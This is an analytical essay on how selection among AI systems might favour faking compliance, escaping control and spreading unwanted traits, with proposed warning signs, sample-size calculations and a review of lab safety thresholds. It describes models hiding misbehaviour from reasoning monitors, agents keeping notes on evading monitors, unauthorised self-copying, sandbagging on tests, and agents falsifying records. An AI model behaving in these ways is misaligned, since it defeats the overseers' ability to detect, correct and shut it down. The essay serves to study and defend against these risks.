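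There is some evidence that AI systems respond to pressure by faking. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised models for misbehaviour visible in the models' written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. This is similar to the result for a penalty of 0.9, although the experiment changed models through training rather than by selecting among competing variants.

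The best defence may be to make control hard to escape, or to make escape weaken whatever escapes. One way to make escape harder, suggested by Bald's eyesalve, is to use several independent checks, so that a system has to get past all of them. *Coevolutionary dynamics of viruses and their defective interfering particles* discusses a proposed HIV treatment that would set an "evolutionary trap", in which any mutation that evades the treatment also weakens the virus so much that resistance can't spread. Another option is to limit the harm a system can do without limiting how often it gets copied, roughly as some antibodies block bacteria's toxins without killing the bacteria. Such antibodies may slow resistance, but *Coexist or eliminate?* warns that this approach is not "evolution-proof".

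Müller, Steels and Szathmáry could reply that the costs will not stay as Lo and Zhao set them. Developers select for intelligence, and a more intelligent system can probably fake compliance or escape at lower cost. In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues also refer to a trade-off between usefulness and controllability, which would raise the cost of real compliance. In the example, the workable range disappears once the cost of faking falls from 0.15 to about 0.11. This argument supports their claim better than the comparison with antibiotics does, but nobody has measured whether the costs of faking and escape are falling.

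### When control ends

Control may end because systems learn to copy themselves without permission or because people stop enforcing the rules. Helping people then still reduces the number of copies compliant systems make, but nobody penalises self-directed systems. If helping reduces a system's copies by 5% and people treat all systems alike, the ratio of compliant to self-directed systems falls by 5% per cycle. After 50 cycles, the ratio is 0.95^50, or about 8%, of its starting value.

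That figure is a ratio between the two types, so the compliant systems' share of the population falls much less at first. If they outnumber self-directed systems by 99 to 1 when control ends, they still make up 88% of the population after 50 cycles, a ratio of 7.6 to 1. Their share falls to 37% after 100 cycles and about 4% after 150. Someone looking only at the first 50 cycles could easily conclude that the compliance was permanent.

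Lo and Zhao assume that a cycle takes between three months and a year. At six months per cycle, 50 cycles take 25 years. Agents that copied themselves and competed every week would complete 50 cycles in less than a year.

If the systems were only faking compliance, their apparent good behaviour would end with the control, without any such delay, because most of the population would have been self-directed all along. The ability to escape may last longer. *Antibiotic resistance increases evolvability and maximizes opportunities across fitness landscapes* (Spagnolo and Dykhuizen, 2026) notes that resistance in bacteria is strongly favoured while the antibiotic is present but only weakly disfavoured after its removal. Similarly, an agent with a note explaining how to get around a monitor would lose little by keeping the note after the monitor was removed.

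Control can also weaken without anyone deciding to end it. To judge AI systems independently, people need some skills that don't depend on AI, and they have less reason to maintain those skills as the systems become more reliable. Lo and Zhao model this by making the strongest possible penalty proportional to the share of people who keep those skills. If that penalty were 0.5 when everyone kept them, it would be 0.1 when only a fifth did, which is too weak to favour compliance in the earlier example.

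Compliance can survive the end of control if people keep rewarding it. If the rewards begin only after compliant systems have become rare, they have to work against that decline. Unlike a developer's penalty, a reward could also come from customers or anyone else who controls something the systems need.

### Does needing people make AI helpful?

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on us. Lo and Zhao argue that dependence alone isn't enough. If one lineage of AI systems improves public health and the healthier population builds more data centres, every lineage can use the new chips, including those that did nothing to improve health. The helpful lineage's work therefore also helps its competitors grow. Helping gives a lineage an advantage only if people treat helpful systems better than the rest.

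In each cycle of the model, a failure affects all of a lineage's instances at once with probability p, for example because of a fault in the weights or data centre they share. The instances then survive only if people restore them or the lineage repairs itself. If people mainly restore the helpful ones, helping raises the chance of surviving such a failure.

Let p be 0.10, so that a typical run of ten cycles contains nine normal cycles and one failure, and let helping reduce an instance's growth by 20% in each normal cycle. At first, assume that people restore every helpful instance and no others, and that the lineage can't repair itself. If no instance helps, the lineage grows fastest until the failure, then disappears. If every instance helps, the lineage grows by a fifth less in each normal cycle and ends at 13% of the size it would have reached if helping didn't slow growth and there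 were no failures. If half the instances help, growth falls by only a tenth per normal cycle, but the lineage loses half its instances in the failure and ends at 19%. If a quarter help, it ends at 16%.

Half is the best share in this example, and in general it is p/c, up to a maximum of 1. A lineage that can repair itself needs less insurance. Let h be its capacity for self-repair divided by people's capacity to restore it. As long as people never make mistakes about which instances helped, selection favours this share of helpful instances:

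p/c − (1 − p)h

With the same numbers, the share falls from 50% without self-repair to 32% when h is 0.2 and 14% when h is 0.4. It reaches zero when h is p/((1 − p)c), or about 0.56. Dependence therefore stops favouring helpful behaviour once a lineage can repair itself a little over half as well as people could restore it.

Growth alone can take a lineage past this point. If people can do only a fixed amount of restoration, doubling the number of instances halves the restoration each one gets, and h doubles. If h starts at 0.2, it reaches 0.8 after the AI population doubles twice, even though the systems have become no better at repairing themselves.

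People's mistakes also weaken the incentive to help, because helping gives less protection when people restore some unhelpful instances and overlook some helpful ones. Even in lineages that cannot repair themselves, selection in the example favours helpfulness only if people get more than about 74% of these decisions right.

Regular rewards are more dependable because they don't require a failure. If people reward the right systems 90% of the time and the wrong ones 10% of the time, a bonus of 25% more copies makes up for the 20% of copies that systems lose by helping, and selection favours systems that always help. But a company that offers the bonus has to pay for it and for finding out which systems deserve it, while its competitors share the benefit of better-behaved AI. Lo and Zhao find that people who check can die out for this reason. They treat the willingness to check as a trait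 passed down through human generations. Companies don't set their budgets that way, but they could stop checking for the same reason, and much sooner.

### What the model leaves out

Each system in the model belongs to a fixed type. A capable system could instead comply only when it recognises a test, and it might get better at recognising tests. Developers can also change a system's type by retraining it. The comparison of penalties leaves out retraining, so it may underestimate what developers can do while they are in control.

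The insurance argument also assumes that instances of a lineage decide independently whether to help, but instances with the same weights and instructions may well all do the same thing. Lo and Zhao consider this case in an appendix and find that selection then favours either complete helpfulness or none. Helpfulness would also be much easier to lose. With p at 0.10, a cost of 0.20 and accurate restoration, it stops being advantageous at an h of about 0.16 rather than 0.56.

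Another assumption, which is harder to defend, is that systems that fake compliance can fool the evaluators who decide on penalties but not the people who later decide which systems to reward or restore. If people had a reliable way to recognise real helpfulness, they would presumably use it in the evaluation too, and if they don't have one, they will also reward fakers.

None of the costs or probabilities comes from data. Lo and Zhao sampled 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they chose as illustrations, and checked how often selection favoured enough helpfulness to sustain the human population. This happened in 2.4% of the combinations, and in 99.7% when they chose more favourable ranges for four of the assumptions. They say these figures are not probabilities of real outcomes, and the difference between them shows how heavily the result depends on the chosen ranges.

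## Warning signs and how to read them

Nobody has measured how much of a disadvantage it is for an AI system to fake compliance or escape control, but some of the consequences would be easier to measure. A cloud company can look for instances that nobody started, and a developer can check whether a trait returns after retraining. Most of these measurements can rise for harmless reasons, and they can fall because a trait helps systems hide.

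### Opportunity and process

An agent that copies itself in a laboratory test shows that AI systems could spread without anyone's approval. Showing that selection is already happening would require evidence that some variants leave more copies than others because of a trait their developers didn't choose. Müller and colleagues accept this distinction. They cite the self-copying experiments to show how close the threat is, but write that the copying is "not yet a consequence of evolution" and only makes the ecosystem scenario possible.

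Signs of opportunity, such as agents' ability to copy themselves, and signs of selection itself can each appear without the other. All of a company's agents might be able to copy themselves while none does, and flattery can spread through customers' choices among assistants that can't copy anything. Opportunity is easier to establish, because one successful test shows that an ability exists. Showing that selection is under way requires at least two counts of the same population, at least one cycle apart, and a record of how many copies each variant left.

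A company is unlikely to find evidence of the process unless it already keeps such records. It should therefore respond to signs of opportunity with cheap precautions, such as better logs, spending limits and rehearsed shutdowns. Responding to signs of the process costs more, because the company has to change what gets copied, which may mean withdrawing a product that sells well.

### Seven signs

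The action thresholds in this table are suggestions, not established standards, and crossing most of them should lead to an investigation before anything more drastic.

| Sign | Evidence of | Who holds the data | What could trigger it falsely | Level that should prompt action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used by instances that no person started or pays for | Opportunity | Cloud companies, laboratories, payment services | Scaling software, forgotten test jobs, criminals using stolen accounts | One case that nobody can explain within a day |
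| Reproduction number (R) outside approved systems | Opportunity; process if R differs between variants because of a trait | Cloud companies and security firms, each in part | People launching copies that look like the agents' own | An estimate above 0.5, or three rises in a row |
| Trait-shaping decisions that no person reviewed | Opportunity | Laboratories | Counting trivial choices; ordinary disagreement among researchers | Researchers who repeat a sample of decisions differ from the agents in a consistent direction |
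| A trait spreading despite developers' repeated efforts | Process, if carriers leave more copies | Developers, and platforms that use their models | A changed test, new kinds of customers, better detection | The share rises again after two separate corrections |
| Time from a decision to retire a model to its last running copy | Opportunity | The developer of a closed model; nobody for an open-weight one | Notice periods, copies kept for research | A copy running past the deadline without an approved exception, or a second postponement |
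| Descendants whose origin nobody can trace | Opportunity | Model-sharing sites, developers, hosts | Careless labelling, models trained from scratch | Any such model in a company's training pipeline; elsewhere, a growing share of use |
| Resistance after a countermeasure | Process, if evasive variants leave more copies | Developers' monitoring teams | Harder tasks, a changed monitor, users sharing tricks | Evasion rises under the countermeasure but not in a comparison group |

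No organisation could measure R across the whole internet, but investigators could estimate it by tracing who started the copies they find. When R is below 1, each copy that a person releases leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) copies in total, so the fraction started by other copies is about R. If investigators traced 100 copies after an outbreak had ended, and found that a criminal launched 40 and other copies launched 60, they would estimate R at 0.6. If they mistook 20 of the criminal's launches for the agents' own, they would get 0.8. Counting before the outbreak ended would usually give too low a figure, because the newest copies would not yet have had time to make more. An alarm at 0.5 leaves some margin, since halving the shutdown rate would raise R from 0.5 to 1.

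How long a developer takes to retire a model means little until we know the reasons for the delay. GPT-4o is due to leave OpenAI's API about 17 months after the company first removed it from ChatGPT. Some of that delay is due to protests, and more is probably due to commitments to business customers. But OpenAI could have switched the model off at any time, so the delay is better evidence of users' influence than of lost control. Open-weight models may run indefinitely, so their continued use is not a new warning.

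Resistance is easiest to recognise with a comparison group. Suppose a company introduces a monitor for agents that falsify their records, and three months later the share of agents evading it has risen from 2% to 6%. This might be resistance, or customers might have started assigning harder tasks, on which agents cheat more. The company could have kept a random tenth of its low-risk agents on the old monitor. If falsification rose as much among them, the new monitor probably isn't the cause. If it stayed near 2% among them, the new monitor is probably favouring whatever gets past it. The two groups must not share memory or skills, or tricks could spread between them. The company would also have to check whether evasive variants were copied more or existing agents had learned the same trick.

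### Rana and Singh's assessment

In their letter to PNAS of July 2026, Rana and Singh propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing ways of managing AI risk. They argue that current rules mostly deal with a model's intended use, capabilities, transparency, human oversight and security. Those rules can miss the point at which a system that changes only with new releases becomes a population of agents that persist, change and undergo selection. Rana and Singh's assessors would examine the whole system around a model for five properties:

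- the ability to replicate or create instances by itself
- prompts, memories, tools, code or other parts that persist and can pass on traits
- ways for variants to arise, such as rewriting, fine-tuning or merging
- selection pressures, including rewards, benchmarks, engagement, market performance, survival and evasion
- access to the outside world through browsers, cloud accounts, robots or an organisation's procedures.

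Rana and Singh's lineage records would also cover reward models and deployment settings. Release would then depend on thresholds. Developers would have to sign each variant, run agents in isolated environments and arrange independent logs of risky tool use, in addition to the earlier limits on renting computing and self-deployment. They would also have to specify shutdown tests in advance, to check that an agent still accepts correction in conditions that differ from its training.

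This proposal has the advantage of covering the scaffold. An assessor who tested only a model's weights would miss the customer-service agent that learned from its notes to give unreasonable refunds. Lineage records would also help investigators find other agents that had read the same notes.

However, the five properties mainly show that selection could overtake human design. The Darwin Gödel Machine has all of them to some degree, even though people wrote its tests and its formula for choosing parents. An assessor could find all five in both this experiment and an escaped population. To tell them apart, the assessor would have to ask who can change the selection criteria and who can stop the copying.

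The thresholds are mostly yes-or-no conditions, which should make them easier to apply. But the letter doesn't report a trial of the assessment, so we don't know whether two assessors would reach the same verdict on the same agent.

### What existing thresholds cover

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic now requires stronger safeguards for self-replication alone. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI defines "autonomous replication and adaptation" as a combination of surviving, replicating, resisting shutdown, acquiring resources and committing crimes that together cause severe harm. It excludes cases that rely on abilities OpenAI already tracks elsewhere, so an agent that copied itself by hacking would probably fall under cybersecurity. OpenAI's listed response is to make this research category a tracked one, which would bring thresholds and safeguards.

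OpenAI tracks an ability only if the company can measure it and the resulting harm would be severe and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe harm" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These criteria suit a weapon or a large cyberattack better than a trait that spreads gradually over two years. Such a trait might not meet them until it had become difficult to remove.

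Both companies do have thresholds for automated research. OpenAI's "High" threshold for self-improvement is a model that helps researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. Its "Critical" threshold is fully automated research. One indicator is an agent that surpasses human research scientists. The other is making improvements as large as the one from the model o1 to o3 five times as fast as in 2024, sustained for several months. At that level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI (2026) still called this framework its foundation in May, when it published a separate one to comply with Californian and European law. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company was rewriting the original framework by August, so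 the thresholds may change.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a lower threshold for speed. The company must observe or expect a doubling in the pace of progress in AI capabilities that automation could plausibly explain to a substantial degree. The pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate over at least three generations of models developed without much help from AI. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if better methods and more computing normally made training nine times as effective each year, a doubled pace would make it 81 times as effective. AI can also meet the threshold by replacing the company's researchers at a competitive cost, which can be up to five times as high. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before is close to Anthropic's threshold but far from OpenAI's fivefold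 one.

Anthropic has since told investors that it has met its threshold, in a prospectus amendment of 10 November 2026, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It based this on its overall rate of progress and on "what we expect from future models". In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card is about one model and the amendment is about where the company's research is heading.

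It makes sense for a company to act on expectations if it may notice a change late. In an earlier amendment, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not always recognised a sharp acceleration immediately and might not recognise one in time in future, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*. In February, Anthropic also said that ruling out its previous research threshold was getting harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like.

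*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay posted on an online forum, notes that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card without an external evaluator. It proposes that independent bodies decide when a model has crossed a threshold, since a company has a commercial interest in the answer. This is a fair point, although independent evaluators would need the company's private records to judge well.

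The European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act's safety duties. The systemic risks it addresses include loss of control over a model, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, and unauthorised self-copying would presumably count. The drafters explain in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* that these duties apply to providers of the most advanced models on the EU market. The code is therefore poorly suited to tracking a trait through thousands of small derivatives, many made by people who have never trained an advanced model.

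Neither company's framework calls for counting how many copies each variant leaves or testing whether an unwanted trait increases that number. The closest measure is Anthropic's goal of an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would log all critical AI development and use AI to look for threats and for training data or processes that conflict with its published principles. Those logs could reveal who made the decisions that shaped a model's traits, but would not show which variants customers kept or downloaders copied.

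Recent proposals also concentrate on capability and speed. On 30 November OpenAI called for common limits on how far AI may surpass people, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). One of the proposed measures is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Two models with the same perplexity could also differ in how much they flatter people. The proposed criterion for crossing the first limit is more relevant here because developers would have to show that they can still monitor a model's behaviour.

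### How fast a trait spreads and how many instances to test

Suppose 1% of instances have an unwanted trait, and each of them leaves 20% more copies per cycle than an instance without it. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.2 each cycle. The two groups are equal after n cycles, where

1.2ⁿ = 99, so n = ln 99/ln 1.2 ≈ 25

The early increase is easy to overlook because the trait's share rises from 1% to only 5.9% in the first ten cycles. It then reaches 28% after twenty cycles and 71% after thirty. With weekly cycles, the trait would spread to half the population in just under six months. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports every three to six months, so that spread could happen between two reports.

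In this example, the share grows from 2% to 3% between about the fourth and sixth cycles. A developer could test a random sample of instances at each time and compare them. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, each sample needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97)/(0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 3,800 instances

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The second bracket reflects how much the two results vary by chance. The developer would expect about 76 carriers in the first sample and 114 in the second. With 500 instances in each sample, the expected numbers would be 10 and 15, and the developer would detect the rise only about 17% of the time.

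After detecting the rise at 3%, the developer would have about 19 more cycles before carriers made up half the population. Waiting until the share reached 4% would reduce the necessary samples to about 1,140 instances and take fewer than two of those cycles. Waiting may make sense for a company whose cycle lasts three months, but not when agents copy one another's notes every hour.

The calculation assumes that instances are independent, but they often aren't, because instances run by the same customer may share a prompt and a memory. If a developer tests 100 instances from each customer, and results from the same customer have a correlation of 0.1, it needs 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9, times as many instances as the calculation gives, which is about 41,000 per sample. Testing a few instances from each of many customers would require fewer in total.

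Testing many traits creates false alarms. A developer who checks 100 unchanging traits every month will get about five significant results each time by chance. Suppose the developer draws both samples again and raises an alarm only if the second comparison also shows a significant change in the same direction. False alarms then fall to about one every eight months, but the chance of catching a real rise from 2% to 3% falls from 80% to 64%.

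### Why evidence may be missing

An absence of warning signs is reassuring only if a problem would probably have produced them. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that unauthorised copies are spreading. If monitoring would detect them 95% of the time, finding nothing should lower that estimate to about 0.6%. If it would detect them only 20% of the time, the estimate should fall to about 8%.

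Several organisations, most of them private, hold the necessary records. A cloud company sees which account rents its chips, a payment service sees where the money came from, and a laboratory sees its own agents' logs. Each could consider its own records normal. Laboratories also run models that the public never sees. The unreleased models behind the acceleration at Anthropic finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express, so someone who followed only public releases would have learned about the acceleration late.

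Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing three kinds of figures, covering AI's share of research, the oversight of agents and the use of computing. Independent evaluators working inside the labs could check these figures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive says the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, and he wants the law to require them at other companies. Evaluators would still need to be free to report what they found. When METR reviewed Anthropic's August report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material, so that readers would at least know how much they had to take on trust.

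Open-weight models may have no record of their parentage. Someone who strips a model's safeguards has a reason not to name the original, so derivatives with labelled parents may be a misleading sample. Suppose 3% of labelled derivatives have a dangerous trait, compared with 20% of unlabelled ones, and 30% of all derivatives are unlabelled. The true share is 8.1%, but a study of labelled derivatives would find about 3% however many it tested. Researchers could reduce this error by comparing the weights of a random sample of unlabelled models with those of known base models, though they would still miss private copies.

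Some systems may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI uses the term "sandbagging" for one form of this, in which a model's results on a safety or capability test differ significantly from its performance under real conditions. Its framework calls for either a test method that overcomes the problem or a cautious estimate of the model's real ability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

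Selection could make this problem worse. Suppose 2% of instances have an unwanted trait and half of these reveal it when tested, so the measured share is 1%. If the trait later spreads to 3% of instances but only a quarter of them reveal it, the measured share falls to 0.75%, and the developer might conclude that its countermeasure was working. To check, it could compare the test results with records of ordinary work in which the system had no sign that it was being tested. If AI systems select or summarise those records, people need to read some of the originals. Anthropic warns in its policy that once AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment, the AI may have manipulated key evidence.
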